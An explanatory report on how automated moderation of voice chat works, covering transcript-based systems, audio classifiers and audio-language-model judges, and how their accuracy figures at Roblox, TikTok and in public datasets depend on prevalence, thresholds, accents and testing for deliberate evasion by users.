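# Testing Speech Moderation Systems Against Evasion Under Realistic Conditions

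## How does automated moderation of speech work, and what does it mean to evade it?

Speech moderation means checking spoken audio on an online service against the service's rules on abuse, threats, sexual content, fraud and the like. Human moderators still handle complaints and hard cases, but there is too much speech for them to check most of the rest. That work falls to speech moderation systems, which are software that decides whether a stretch of speech breaks a rule. The game platform Roblox carries millions of minutes of voice chat a day in 30 languages, and its *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports a peak load of 10,000 requests a second on its software.

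Multiplayer games are a well-documented setting for speech moderation because strangers talk there live and often angrily. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) follows the start-up Modulate, whose system ToxMod checks voice chat in the shooter Call of Duty. Video platforms also moderate speech, in both uploads and livestreams. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that TikTok runs on both, in more than 100 regions. Voice messages are another setting. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports clips that users had altered to get past moderation on the messaging app WeChat, as well as on YouTube, TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Voice assistants differ slightly because one of the two speakers is a machine. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier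 that checked both the user's speech and the assistant's reply, and blocked the reply in certain high-severity categories.

Platforms respond to flagged speech in different ways. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* describes a second model that chooses the consequence, starting with a warning and escalating if the behaviour continues. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports over 8 million warnings and over 8.3 million enforcements, such as chat restrictions, since the launch of Black Ops 6. Those totals combine voice chat, text chat and usernames, so they don't show how many were for speech. ToxMod can also involve a human moderator. In the scenario Olaizola Rosenblat uses to explain it, the moderator receives a recording and a transcript while the software temporarily restricts the speaker's communication. The consequence matters for testing because a mistaken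 mute in the middle of a match is much worse than a mistaken warning. A platform that mutes automatically therefore needs fewer false alarms than one that only sends clips to a reviewer.

### From the microphone to a clip

Suppose a player tells a teammate, "You are an idiot, please just leave this team now." The sentence has ten words and one insult, and is mild for the setting. Several things can go wrong before any model receives it.

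During capture, a cheap headset, a fan or the game's own sound from a loudspeaker can mask part of a word. During transmission, the voice service compresses the sound, and a lost packet of data can blank out a syllable. The system must also find the speech and cut it into clips. Roblox runs a detector that passes on only the stretches containing a human voice, which cut the load on the main model by about 10% and helped with noisy microphones. Such a detector can also mistake real speech for noise and discard it, and later stages cannot recover what was lost.

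When a system cuts speech into clips, longer clips provide more context but delay the verdict. Roblox chose a 15-second window after finding that 75% of utterances in its voice chat were shorter than that. A cut between "You are an" and "idiot" leaves neither clip with the whole insult. A cut just before "You are an idiot" may separate it from the friendly joke that explained it.

### Transcript-based systems

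The oldest of the three main designs applies text moderation to a transcript of the speech. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts the speech into text, a text classifier scores the transcript, and the system flags the clip if the score passes a threshold. The classifier may combine a list of banned terms with a neural network that takes the whole sentence into account. Vendors rarely publish their architecture, but Wang and colleagues infer from the way commercial products respond to requests that most of them work like this.

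Transcribing speech and then filtering the text lets platforms use the text filters they already own, and a moderator can read a transcript faster than they can play a recording. But transcription adds delay and loses information. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the combined delay of a small speech recogniser and a text classifier at 250 to 320 milliseconds, and notes that whispering and vocal stress are lost in transcription. Transcription errors also carry over to the classifier, as when the
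transcript reads "transfer 100" but the speaker said "transfer 1000", an example from the same paper.

In the example sentence, transcription is the step most likely to cause an error. If the recogniser drops "idiot", the text classifier receives only a curt request to leave a team and correctly lets it pass. Even with a perfect transcript, the classifier can err, because the same ten words between two laughing friends are banter. Ye and colleagues describe systems at TikTok that miss violations when the evidence is in the sound but not the transcript, and penalise harmless clips when the transcript keeps risky words but loses the context that excused them.

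Word error rate, the standard measure of transcription, hides this because it gives every word the same weight, although some words matter more to a moderation rule. The rate is the number of words that the recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Dropping "idiot" is one error in ten words, a rate of 10%. The transcript "You are an idiot, leave the team now" loses "please" and "just" and turns "this" into "the", a rate of 30%, but it keeps the insult, so the text classifier can still detect it.

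When training their own model, Ye and colleagues at TikTok compared two mixtures of training tasks under the same total budget, one weighted towards transcription and the other towards answering questions about audio. The transcription-heavy model had a word or character error rate of 20.29% on FLEURS, a multilingual speech test, against 29.90% for the other. But it did worse at moderation, which the team measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a system catches more violations with fewer false flags. The transcription-heavy model scored 0.459 on sexual content and 0.517 on violence, while the other scored 0.565 and 0.580. The result shows that word error rate alone isn't enough to choose a moderation model. It doesn't show that better transcription harms moderation, because the rest of the two models' training also differed.

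### Audio classifiers

An audio classifier labels the sound directly, without producing a transcript. Its main attraction is lower cost. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, told Olaizola Rosenblat that an hour of audio costs as much to process as millions of tokens (word fragments) of text. To avoid fully analyzing every conversation, ToxMod first runs a light check for early signals such as shouting, crying or a player who has gone unusually quiet, and runs a closer analysis only if it finds them. This saves money and protects some privacy, but the light check can miss abusive speech. An insult in a flat, calm voice, for example, may show few of these signals.

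Roblox has described its classifier in the most detail. The classifier relies on transcripts only during training, because transcribing all voice chat on the platform would have been too slow and too expensive. When the company began, it had almost no labelled recordings, and labelling thousands of hours by hand in each language would have taken years. Roblox therefore built a pipeline to label recordings automatically. The pipeline cuts voice chat at silences, transcribes the pieces with publicly available automatic speech recognition (ASR), and runs the company's existing text filter on the transcripts. The filter's output becomes the label for the original audio, and a neural network learns to predict that label directly from the audio.

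Roblox also shrank the network to make it faster. An early version with 96 million parameters needed 102 milliseconds of computation for each second of speech. Roblox then used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", to produce a version with 48 million parameters that needed 50 milliseconds. The production system has since grown to 320 million parameters.

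When the system is in use, the voice detector passes the example sentence to the classifier in a clip of up to 15 seconds, and the classifier gives a separate score for each kind of violation. Roblox lists eight kinds for the current open version of the model, including harassment, profanity, discrimination, sexual content and requests for personal information. One clip can score high on several. If the harassment score passes the threshold, the consequence model takes over. Transcription errors can't occur at this stage, but they may have affected the training data. If the labelling pipeline dropped the insult from a training clip, that clip was probably labelled harmless. Roblox accepted some of these errors to get more training data and kept human labels for checking the result. Its 2026 model adds 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech to 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech.

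Transcripts can teach a sound-only model in a second way, which Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, worked out at Roblox. A text encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The team took a ready-made encoder, froze it, and trained the audio classifier on two goals at once:

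total loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × alignment loss

The classification loss penalises wrong labels. The alignment loss penalises the classifier when its internal vector for a clip lies far from the text encoder's vector for that clip's transcript. In the version that worked best, the clip's vector should lie closer to the vector for its own transcript than to the vectors for other clips' transcripts in the same training batch. After training, the engineers discard the text encoder, and the classifier runs on sound alone.

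The best setting of α was 0.1, which puts nine tenths of the weight on alignment. On English voice chat, it raised average precision (much the same score as TikTok's, here out of 100) from 58.15 to 62.84 across four categories. Racist speech improved most, from 66.26 to 77.25. Bullying rose only from 37.15 to 40.84, while profanity scored above 93 with or without alignment. Bullying is harder to detect because it depends on who says what to whom, much of which lies outside a 15-second clip, whereas profanity is largely a matter of particular words. Even without "idiot", the example sentence can still be bullying if the whole team repeats it every evening, but a classifier that receives one clip at a time cannot detect that repetition.

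### Audio-language models as judges

In the newest design, an audio-language model, a large language model that accepts sound as input, classifies the clip. The rules are written in the prompt, so a platform can change them without retraining the model. For example, *Beyond Content* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether the audio is harmful and to answer with one of seven categories if it is, or "Not-Harmful" if it isn't.

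*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tests judges that receive a spoken dialogue and a description of the unsafe categories, and return a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means safe. The researchers made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless synthetic dialogues, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe one, across eight categories and five levels of severity. Most earlier collections of abusive speech contain isolated utterances, so they cannot be used to test whether a judge follows a conversation. The researchers gave the judges the audio, the transcript or both. The audio contained evidence that the transcript lacked, but giving a judge both did not always help, and in some configurations one input interfered with the other.

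This design introduces two new sources of error in scoring the example sentence. The same model may score the sentence differently under a different prompt, and a model that accepts sound may make little use of it.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this by comparing speech language models with pipelines that transcribed the audio and passed the text to the same underlying language model. On sorting news items by topic, the model Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its matching pipeline, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found something close to a literal transcript in the models' intermediate computations. On a test of positive and negative sentiment, two thirds of the errors that Ultravox shared with its pipeline involved a damaged transcript, which is unsurprising because losing one "not" can reverse a sentence's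 meaning. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged more from its pipeline. None of these tasks was moderation, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, an audio-language model may work internally like a transcript-based system, so a buyer should not assume that it avoids that system's failures.

TikTok's results are more encouraging for sound. Ye and colleagues replaced the transcript with the audio itself, kept the accompanying metadata and fully retrained the model for the task. The score for sexual content rose from 0.447 to 0.554, and the score for violence rose from 0.559 to 0.580, though the margins of error for violence overlapped. The gains may come from tone, from avoiding transcription mistakes or from fitting the model to the policy, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. Some systems combine audio and transcripts. *AudioGuard* (2026), for example, pairs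 a sound detector with a transcript-based classifier.

### Thresholds and the basic measures

All three designs usually produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. The example sentence can still go undetected at this last step. If a model gives it a harassment score of 0.6, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The invented counts below show the results of applying a threshold to 10,000 clips.

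| | System flags the clip | System lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating clips that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are violations, here 60 of 159, or 38%. Precision is low because prevalence, the share of all clips that are violations, is only 1%. If the same model with the same threshold screened 10,000 user-reported clips, half of them violations, it would flag 3,000 violations and 50 harmless clips, and its precision would be 98%.

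Roblox makes the same point about its own classifier, whose strong early results came from a test set where violations were about as common as in user reports. The company therefore started with conservative thresholds when it applied the model to all voice chat. For the current open model, it set the false positive rate at 1% in each language, and at that rate the model catches 61% of violations.

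Every cell in the table also depends on a human decision about what counts as a violation, and people disagree about mild cases such as "You are an idiot." A system cannot be much more certain about these cases than the people who labeled them. In a listening check by Ivry and Watanabe, raters marked as unsafe 90% of the mildest unsafe dialogues, all of those at the three highest severity levels, and 15% of the safe dialogues.

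### Natural variation, deliberate evasion and clean benchmarks

Speech moderation systems miss prohibited speech because of natural variation or deliberate evasion. Natural variation includes differences in accent, age, device or surroundings that the speaker did not choose in order to evade detection. Deliberate evasion means changing how something is said or sounds so that people still understand it but the system misses it.

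A tester often cannot tell from the sound alone whether a speaker is trying to evade moderation. A muffled voice may come from a bad microphone or from someone who has learned that muffling works. Even an obviously artificial voice is weak evidence of evasion. *Voicemod brings real-time voice skins directly into League of Legends* (Smith, 2026) reports that players of that game can now choose how they sound, through a partnership between the voice-changing company Voicemod and the game's maker, Riot Games. Others change their voices for protection. Modulate sold custom voices before it built ToxMod, and according to Olaizola Rosenblat, the first thing studios wanted was a way to make every female player sound male so that women would attract less harassment.

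Ordinary variation in audio and deliberate evasion call for different statistics. A tester can sample accents and headsets in the proportions in which they occur and report an average. But an evader chooses whichever alteration works, so a system can do well on average across many alterations and still fail against the one that evaders use. A test of evasion should therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the evader knows, can do and is trying to achieve.

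Wang and colleagues count an evasion as successful when human annotators give the original and altered clips the same label but the software gives them different ones. For the example sentence, the system must flag the plain version and pass the altered one, and listeners must still understand the altered version as the same insult. The speaker gains nothing from the alteration if the system never caught the plain version, or if the altered version gets past the software but the teammate can't make out the words. The error finding rate is based on this condition and measures the share of altered test clips that a system misses, among clips whose unaltered version it caught.

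Most published scores come from clean benchmarks, which are fixed test sets of clear recordings that nobody has altered to avoid detection. Everyone can run the same clips, and a drop in the score after an update points to a fault in the update. But these benchmarks leave out most of what can go wrong between the microphone and the threshold. Many have no human speakers. OpenAI built much of its GPT‑4o voice testing by converting written test questions into synthetic speech, and it warned that this may fail to capture intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Synthetic speech can also shift the scores. When Ivry and Watanabe re-synthesised single turns of harmless dialogues without changing a word, their judges rated the dialogues safer by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

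Real recordings don't automatically solve the problem, because filtering can skew them. Ye and colleagues found that the quality filters applied to TikTok's own traffic tended to keep clear speech in widely spoken languages and discard the noisy and ambiguous clips that a moderation model most needs to learn from. Their finding is about training data, but similar filters will skew a test set in the same way.

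The system that scores best on clean audio may not score best in noise. In Billa's sentiment test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a pipeline that transcribes speech and then analyzes the transcript by 2.0 percentage points on clean audio. Gemini trailed the pipeline by 5.6 points when babble from other talkers was as loud as the speech itself (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels).

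## How accurate are these systems on ordinary speech?

The fullest public record of accuracy on real voice chat comes from Roblox, which has released three versions of its audio classifier for anyone to download, in 2024, 2025 and June 2026. Roblox reported an average precision of 94.48% when it released the 2024 model, and a year later reported that the same model caught only 30.9% of violations. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things on test sets with very different shares of violations.

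### The three Roblox classifiers

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | about 300 million |
| Training speech | 2,374 hours | over 100,000 hours | about 280,000 hours |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| English recall at a 1% false positive rate | 30.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| English precision at that threshold | – | 63.9% | 68.5% |

Roblox trained its 2024 model on machine-labelled speech alone. *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* describes two stages of training for its successor. Engineers first trained the network on machine-labelled speech, overrepresenting abusive clips so that the data included enough of the rare violations. They then fine-tuned it on human-labelled clips, because labels made from transcripts miss some of what happens in voice chat. They also added a layer that shortens the signal early in processing,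 so the new model needs 20% to 30% less computing time than the old one despite being larger.

The announcement reports English recall of 59.1% for the 2025 model, while Roblox's model card reports 58.2%. The calculations below use the model card's figure because the card also reports precision.

Roblox reports 61% recall for its 2026 model, averaged over all 30 languages and weighted by how much its users speak each. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 59.1%, which covers only English, because several of the added languages score far lower. Over the eight languages that both models support, Roblox reports a 14% relative gain in recall. At a 1% false positive rate, the 2026 model misses about a third of English violations. Roblox has also described its system as more accurate than human moderators, but the announcement gives no figures for that comparison.

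### What average precision measures

To compute average precision, a tester sorts the test clips by score, from most to least suspicious, and lowers the threshold one clip at a time. Recall rises along the way, and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, which *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) writes as

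average precision = ∫ precision d(recall)

On a small test set, average precision can be calculated by averaging the precision at each violation in the ranking. If a model ranks four clips in the order violation, harmless, violation, harmless, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first violation and 2 out of 3 at the second, so average precision is 83%. If each harmless clip is replaced with ten copies of itself, the second violation drops to twelfth place, where precision is 2 out of 12. Average precision falls to 58%, even though the model and its scores are the same.

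According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, a random classifier's average precision equals the prevalence, which here is the share of clips that are violations. An average precision of 60% is therefore excellent if 3% of the clips are violations, but almost worthless if 57% are.

### Why one model scored both 94.48% and 30.9%

The 94.48% came from the easy kind of test set. Roblox lists 42.73% of its 9,795 clips as free of violations. The other 57% broke a rule, so a model that guessed at random would have scored about 57%. Half of the clips contained profanity. Roblox left out its "other" category, which covers rarer subjects such as drugs and self-harm.

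The 30.9% is the model's recall at one strict threshold, where it flags 1% of harmless clips. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out that recall does not change with the share of violations in the test set, so the figure is low mainly because of the strict limit on false positives, and rarity alone cannot explain it. Average precision also counts results at loose thresholds that no platform could apply to all its voice chat, and precision does depend on the share of violations. At a threshold that catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless clips, precision is 90% if violations make up 57% of the test set and 18% if they make up 3%.

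A rough calculation suggests that one unchanged model could come close to producing both published figures. If the scores of harmless clips and the scores of violations follow separate bell curves of the same width, just far enough apart for the model to catch 30.9% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, its average precision would be about 92% on a test set with 57% violations and about 37% on one with 3%.

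The bell curves are only an assumption, and the remaining two or three points could come from clearer clips in the 2024 test set. Changes in the rules may also have contributed. Roblox refined its voice policy over time and gave the 2025 model a separate output for clips labeled under the old policy. Some of the violations that the 2024 model missed may be ones it was never trained to flag.

Prevalence also distorts comparisons between categories, such as the gap between profanity (95) and bullying (41) in Liu and colleagues' tests. Profanity made up 64% of the hours in their English test set, bullying 15% and racist speech 11%. Random guessing would therefore have scored around 64 on profanity and 15 on bullying, which accounts for much of the gap. But racist speech was rarer than bullying and still scored far higher, so bullying is also harder to detect.

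### Working back to prevalence

Roblox does not state how common violations are in the test sets for its newer models, but the published figures are enough to work it out. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows how to compute precision at any prevalence from recall and the false positive rate:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

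Rearranged, the formula gives the ratio of violations to harmless clips:

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) = (precision × false positive rate) / (recall × (1 − precision))

For the 2025 model in English, the top of the right-hand fraction is 0.639 × 0.01 = 0.00639, and the bottom is 0.582 × 0.361 = 0.210. The ratio is 0.0304, which means a prevalence of about 3%. This assumes a false positive rate of exactly 1%. A rate of 0.8% would give a prevalence of 2.4%, and a rate of 1.2% would give 3.5%.

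With recall and the false positive rate held fixed, the same model would produce these results on 100,000 clips:

| Prevalence | Violations | Violations flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 29,100 | 500 | 98% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,746 | 970 | 64% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 175 | 997 | 15% |

At 0.3% prevalence, a moderator who reviewed the flagged clips would meet nearly six false alarms for every real violation.

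It is harder to tell which row applies to a live service. Roblox describes the 2025 test data as resembling its voice chat traffic, so 3% is a reasonable guess for Roblox. The company also reports detecting violations in 0.01% of the content users uploaded in late 2024, but that figure combines voice with text, avatars and games, and excludes violations the software missed. A service where people mostly talk to friends could easily have a tenth of Roblox's prevalence.

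The calculation also shows that the share of violations differs between Roblox's test sets. The 2026 model's precision is 94.9% for Polish and 68.5% for English, but about 20% of the Polish test clips must have been violations. At the English prevalence, Polish precision would be about 71%. In Portuguese, the implied prevalence fell from 9% on the 2025 card to 3% on the 2026 card, so Roblox evidently changed the test set between releases. Comparing the two cards line by line is therefore risky, even on recall, because the new clips may be easier or harder.

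Roblox calibrated the 2025 model so that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a violation in Roblox voice chat. If violations are rarer in another studio's voice chat, the same score means a lower chance there, and a studio that downloads the model has to recalibrate it on its own recordings.

Even a 1% false positive rate adds up for people who talk a lot. An hour of continuous speech makes 240 clips of 15 seconds. If errors were spread evenly, a player who broke no rules in that hour could expect two or three false flags.

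### Public datasets and the value of tone

Roblox keeps its test clips private, so comparisons between different developers' systems depend on public datasets. These datasets usually use the label "toxic", a loose term for abuse, hate, obscenity and threats.

The dataset covering the most languages is Meta's *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024). It contains 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, taken from the web and from Common Voice, a public collection of transcribed speech. A text filter first searched the transcripts for likely toxicity. Native speakers then listened to the clips, which lasted two to eight seconds in English and Spanish, and recorded whether any toxicity came from the words, the tone or a veiled threat. They confirmed toxicity in 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones, even though the filter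 had increased the share of toxic clips in the sample.

The team also trained a classifier that can work from either sound or a transcript, which allows a fairly direct comparison. They measured the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic clip higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On the English test set, the classifier reached 0.75 from transcripts and 0.63 from sound. At a precision of about 40%, it found 67% of toxic clips from transcripts and 23% from sound. But averaged over all 30 languages, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. The dataset gives transcripts some advantage, because a filter that reads transcripts chose many of the clips. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the collection towards toxicity in the words.

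Tone gets more attention in *ToxicTone*, a Mandarin dataset from National Taiwan University. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) cut web audio into clips of two to ten seconds and kept those whose transcripts a text classifier flagged as toxic. At least four annotators then judged each clip. The dataset has 52,062 clips (93 hours), of which 32% were toxic.

The researchers compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. A classifier using transcript features scored 57.5. Adding features from a model of vocal emotion raised the score to 62.5, and adding general acoustic features as well raised it to 64.2. The emotion features increased recall from 59% to 70% while precision stayed at 56%, so the system caught more toxic speech without increasing the share of its flags that were false alarms. Some of the further gain from the acoustic features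 may not come from tone, because those features also carry information about the words. However, the transcript filter had already removed most clips with polite words and a hostile tone, where vocal cues should help most.

The same tests show that a classifier can transfer poorly to new speech. On ToxicTone, the MuTox classifier had a recall of 22% and an F1 of 29.4, whereas flagging every clip would have given an F1 of 48.6. Labeling differences may partly explain the low scores, since the ToxicTone annotators also counted sarcasm, which the MuTox guidelines do not list.

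The largest reported gains from tone come from ToxiAlert-Bench, the English dataset that *Beyond Content* introduced. It contains 32,561 clips (about 61 hours), half of them toxic. Of these, 19,745 come from eight older collections, including audiobooks, celebrity interviews and the sitcom Friends, and the other 12,816 are synthetic. Audio-language models first labelled the real recordings, then two experts labelled every clip in the dataset. Each toxic clip is also labelled by whether the toxicity comes from the words, the voice or both. Only 9,921 of the 296,717 recordings in the original collections (3.3%) were toxic, so the even balance comes from selecting clips and adding synthetic ones.

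The team's own classifier, ToxiAlert, correctly labelled 92% of sarcastic clips, 98% of horror clips and 98% of sexual clips when only the voice made them toxic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not trained on the dataset, correctly labelled 62%, 63% and 23%. ToxiAlert's scores may overstate how well a classifier can learn to detect harmful tone, because of the make-up of the dataset. Of the 6,728 clips that are toxic through voice alone, 6,408 are synthetic, according to the counts in *Beyond Content*. The researchers wrote these clips with GPT-4o and generated the speech with voice characters chosen for their sinister, mocking or sexual manner. A classifier could do well by recognising those characters. The dataset also includes an equal number of harmless synthetic clips, so a classifier cannot succeed just by telling synthetic speech from real speech.

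ToxiAlert did much worse when the same three kinds of toxicity came from the words, or from words and voice together, as in the real recordings. Its accuracy ranged from 13% to 67% across these groups, though some are very small. The tone-only clips also match most platforms' rules poorly. More than 70% of them are sarcasm or horror, neither of which is among Roblox's eight kinds of violation.

On the simpler task of telling toxic clips from harmless ones, ToxiAlert was right 86.3% of the time. DeToxy, an older type of audio classifier, reached 85.7% after training on the same data. ToxiAlert's accuracy fell to 81.7% without the part that learns whether toxicity is in the words or the voice. This is evidence that labelling the source of toxicity during training helps, but it doesn't show how much tone contributes, because both versions received the same audio.

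A commercial moderation service from the Chinese company NetEase scored 50.5%, about what a system would get by flagging nothing. The cause may be a different policy or weak support for English.

ToxiAlert also produced many false alarms on DeToxy-B, a dataset of English clips that it had not trained on and whose toxicity labels are based only on the words. It caught 81% of the toxic clips, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic clips and on harmless ones) was 72%, which implies that it also flagged 36% of the harmless clips. If 3% of clips were toxic, as in Roblox's English test set, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

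### Judging whole conversations

Each of Ivry and Watanabe's 24,000 spoken dialogues differs from its harmless original in only one turn, so a tester can trace a change in a judge's score to that turn. The dialogues have three to ten turns, and any of them can be the unsafe one.

The main measure is sensitivity. For each of the five levels of severity, the researchers calculated how far the average safety score fell below that of the harmless originals, and then took the smallest of the five falls:

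sensitivity = smallest value of (average score of harmless dialogues − average score of unsafe dialogues at one severity level)

If a judge gives harmless dialogues an average score of 0.9 and the least detectable level of unsafe dialogues an average of 0.6, its sensitivity is 0.3. A negative value means the judge rated unsafe dialogues at some level as safer, on average, than the harmless originals. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how well judges ordered the severity levels. Neither measure uses a threshold, so the results cannot be converted into recall or compared with Roblox's figures.

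The most sensitive judge in the main evaluation was Llama, a text model that received transcripts instead of sound. Its sensitivity was 0.457 with exact transcripts, but fell by more than a third, to 0.282, with transcripts from a large version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Whisper's word error rate on the unsafe turns was only 1.95%. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence of harm is often in very few words, so a few mistakes can remove it. A smaller version of Whisper had a word error rate of 5.27%, over twice as high, but Llama's sensitivity was almost the same, at 0.288. Which words are missing matters more than how many, as with "idiot" in the ten-word insult.

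Audio improved the ordering of severity in most categories. Giving judges both audio and transcripts raised the score for hate from about 0.54 to 0.71 and for deception from 0.61 to 0.76. The audio-language model MERaLiON was most sensitive when it received only audio. Another, Audio Flamingo 3, was more sensitive with only transcripts (0.28) than with only audio (0.154), and giving it both was no better than giving it transcripts alone.

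Adding sound to the transcript interfered most clearly with Qwen2-Audio. Its average sensitivity barely changed, but its verdict depended heavily on where the unsafe turn came. The average difference in sensitivity between an unsafe last turn and an unsafe first turn rose from 0.029 to 0.294. In a separate comparison of six judges, adding sound lowered Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity from about zero to −0.114. The two evaluations gave different results for how well the model detects unsafe speech, which is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

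To test whether the judges used tone, the researchers scrambled the audio to remove the words but keep the rhythm and loudness. Some effects of the sound remained, so the judges were responding to more than words, but this did not always improve their scores.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of input. Rewording it changed a judge's sensitivity by up to 0.4, which is nearly as large as the best sensitivity in the main evaluation. A platform therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt, recogniser and input it plans to use.

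### The missing evaders

None of these datasets identifies speakers who were trying not to be caught. Audiobook readers, interview guests and actors had no moderation system to avoid, and the synthetic voices spoke whatever text the researchers supplied. Roblox's recordings probably include some evasion, because its players know the platform issues warnings. But the company reports one recall figure for all violations in a language, which doesn't show how well the model detects disguised ones. Roblox also left disruptive audio out of the 2026 evaluation, although the model has a category for it.

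How researchers choose clips makes the gap worse. Luo and colleagues started with about 770,000 clips for ToxicTone and discarded more than 700,000 because a text classifier gave their transcripts low toxicity scores. If a speaker had disguised an insult well enough to spoil the transcript, this filter would usually have removed the clip before any annotator heard it. Recall on ToxicTone is therefore measured on violations that a transcript-based filter had mostly already found. MuTox has a milder form of this problem because its annotators also checked clips that its text filter had passed as clean.

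## How do accents, languages and speakers' ages change the errors?

Most people whom a speech moderation system mishears aren't trying to evade it, but have an accent, a dialect or a young voice that was rare in the system's training recordings. A recogniser learns from those recordings which sounds usually make up which words. An unfamiliar pronunciation can sound more like a different word to the recogniser, which then outputs that word. *CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from educational software, where "The girl is sleeping" became "The gail is leaping".

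A shift like that can remove an insult from a transcript or add one. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected YouTube's and Amazon's automatic transcripts of 7,013 videos from popular children's channels. In one transcript "crab" became "crap", and in another "brave" became "rape". Their counts of highly inappropriate words total 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube across the channels. The two services may differ in how they censor swearing, and the researchers did not separate the results by accent or age. Still, a text filter would have flagged far more harmless videos using Amazon's transcripts than using YouTube's.

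Audio classifiers also learn from recordings, often with labels made from transcripts, so they may give a low score to an insult spoken in a rare accent.

When a system misses abuse, the target gets no protection, but when it flags harmless speech, the speaker may lose voice chat because of how they talk. People often play with others from their own region, so missed abuse may be concentrated in the communities whose speech the system handles worst.

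### Accents and dialects of English

When Koenecke and colleagues compared five commercial speech recognisers in 2020, using over 2,000 matched utterances, the recognisers got about twice as many words wrong for speakers of African American English. Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount this result in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*.

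Current recognisers make fewer errors, but the gap remains. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 recognisers on 230 clips from online videos, ten for each of 23 English accents. They grouped the speakers in three ways:

- native and non-native speakers
- speakers of standard American English and everyone else
- native speakers, speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines where English is a common second language, and speakers who learned it as a foreign language

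The split between native and non-native speakers was the most informative. Word error rates were higher for non-native speakers, by amounts ranging from 2.15 percentage points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Comparing standard American English with everything else hid much of this gap, because it grouped the easier native accents with the harder non-native ones. Second-language English was the hardest for many recognisers. The ten best recognisers had error rates of 6.58% to 12.96% on it, compared with 4.38% to 6.96% on native English.

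The 12.96% figure is for Velma-2, a speech recogniser from Modulate, the company that makes ToxMod. The benchmark measures transcription, not moderation, so the figure is not ToxMod's miss rate. But a studio buying voice moderation has good reason to ask for results by accent.

The clips total about an hour, or roughly two and a half minutes for each of the 23 accents. That is enough to compare broad groups but too little to rank individual accents. Google's Gemini sorted the videos by accent before human raters checked the labels, which may have favoured strong, easily recognised accents.

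Al-Ali and colleagues controlled the words more tightly, using a test set in which 88 speakers read the same answers aloud. Three English tutors rated the strength of each speaker's accent. Across eight recognisers, the error rate roughly doubled from native to heavily accented speech. The tutors also judged 402 recordings from two of the speakers. Whisper, the best recogniser on this measure, still made an error in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted, and the two weakest made one in 71% to 80%. If the same holds for abuse, teammates can understand an insult that the system misses.

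Error rates were much higher on single words (34% to 68%) than on sentences (7% to 24%), where the surrounding words help. An insult shouted on its own lacks that context. When the researchers supplied the question that came before each answer, the recognisers made fewer errors overall, especially on single words and in stronger accents. But they also became more likely to output the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. In moderation, a recogniser given context could likewise replace an unexpected insult with a harmless word.

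Different features of a dialect cause different errors. Mojarad and Tang ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with African American speakers and looked at two features of the dialect. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping a consonant at the end of a word, as when "test" becomes "tes'", mostly caused errors in that word and had little effect on the utterance's error rate. If that word is essential to a threat, a transcript-based system can miss the violation. Larger or better-trained versions of the recognisers made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

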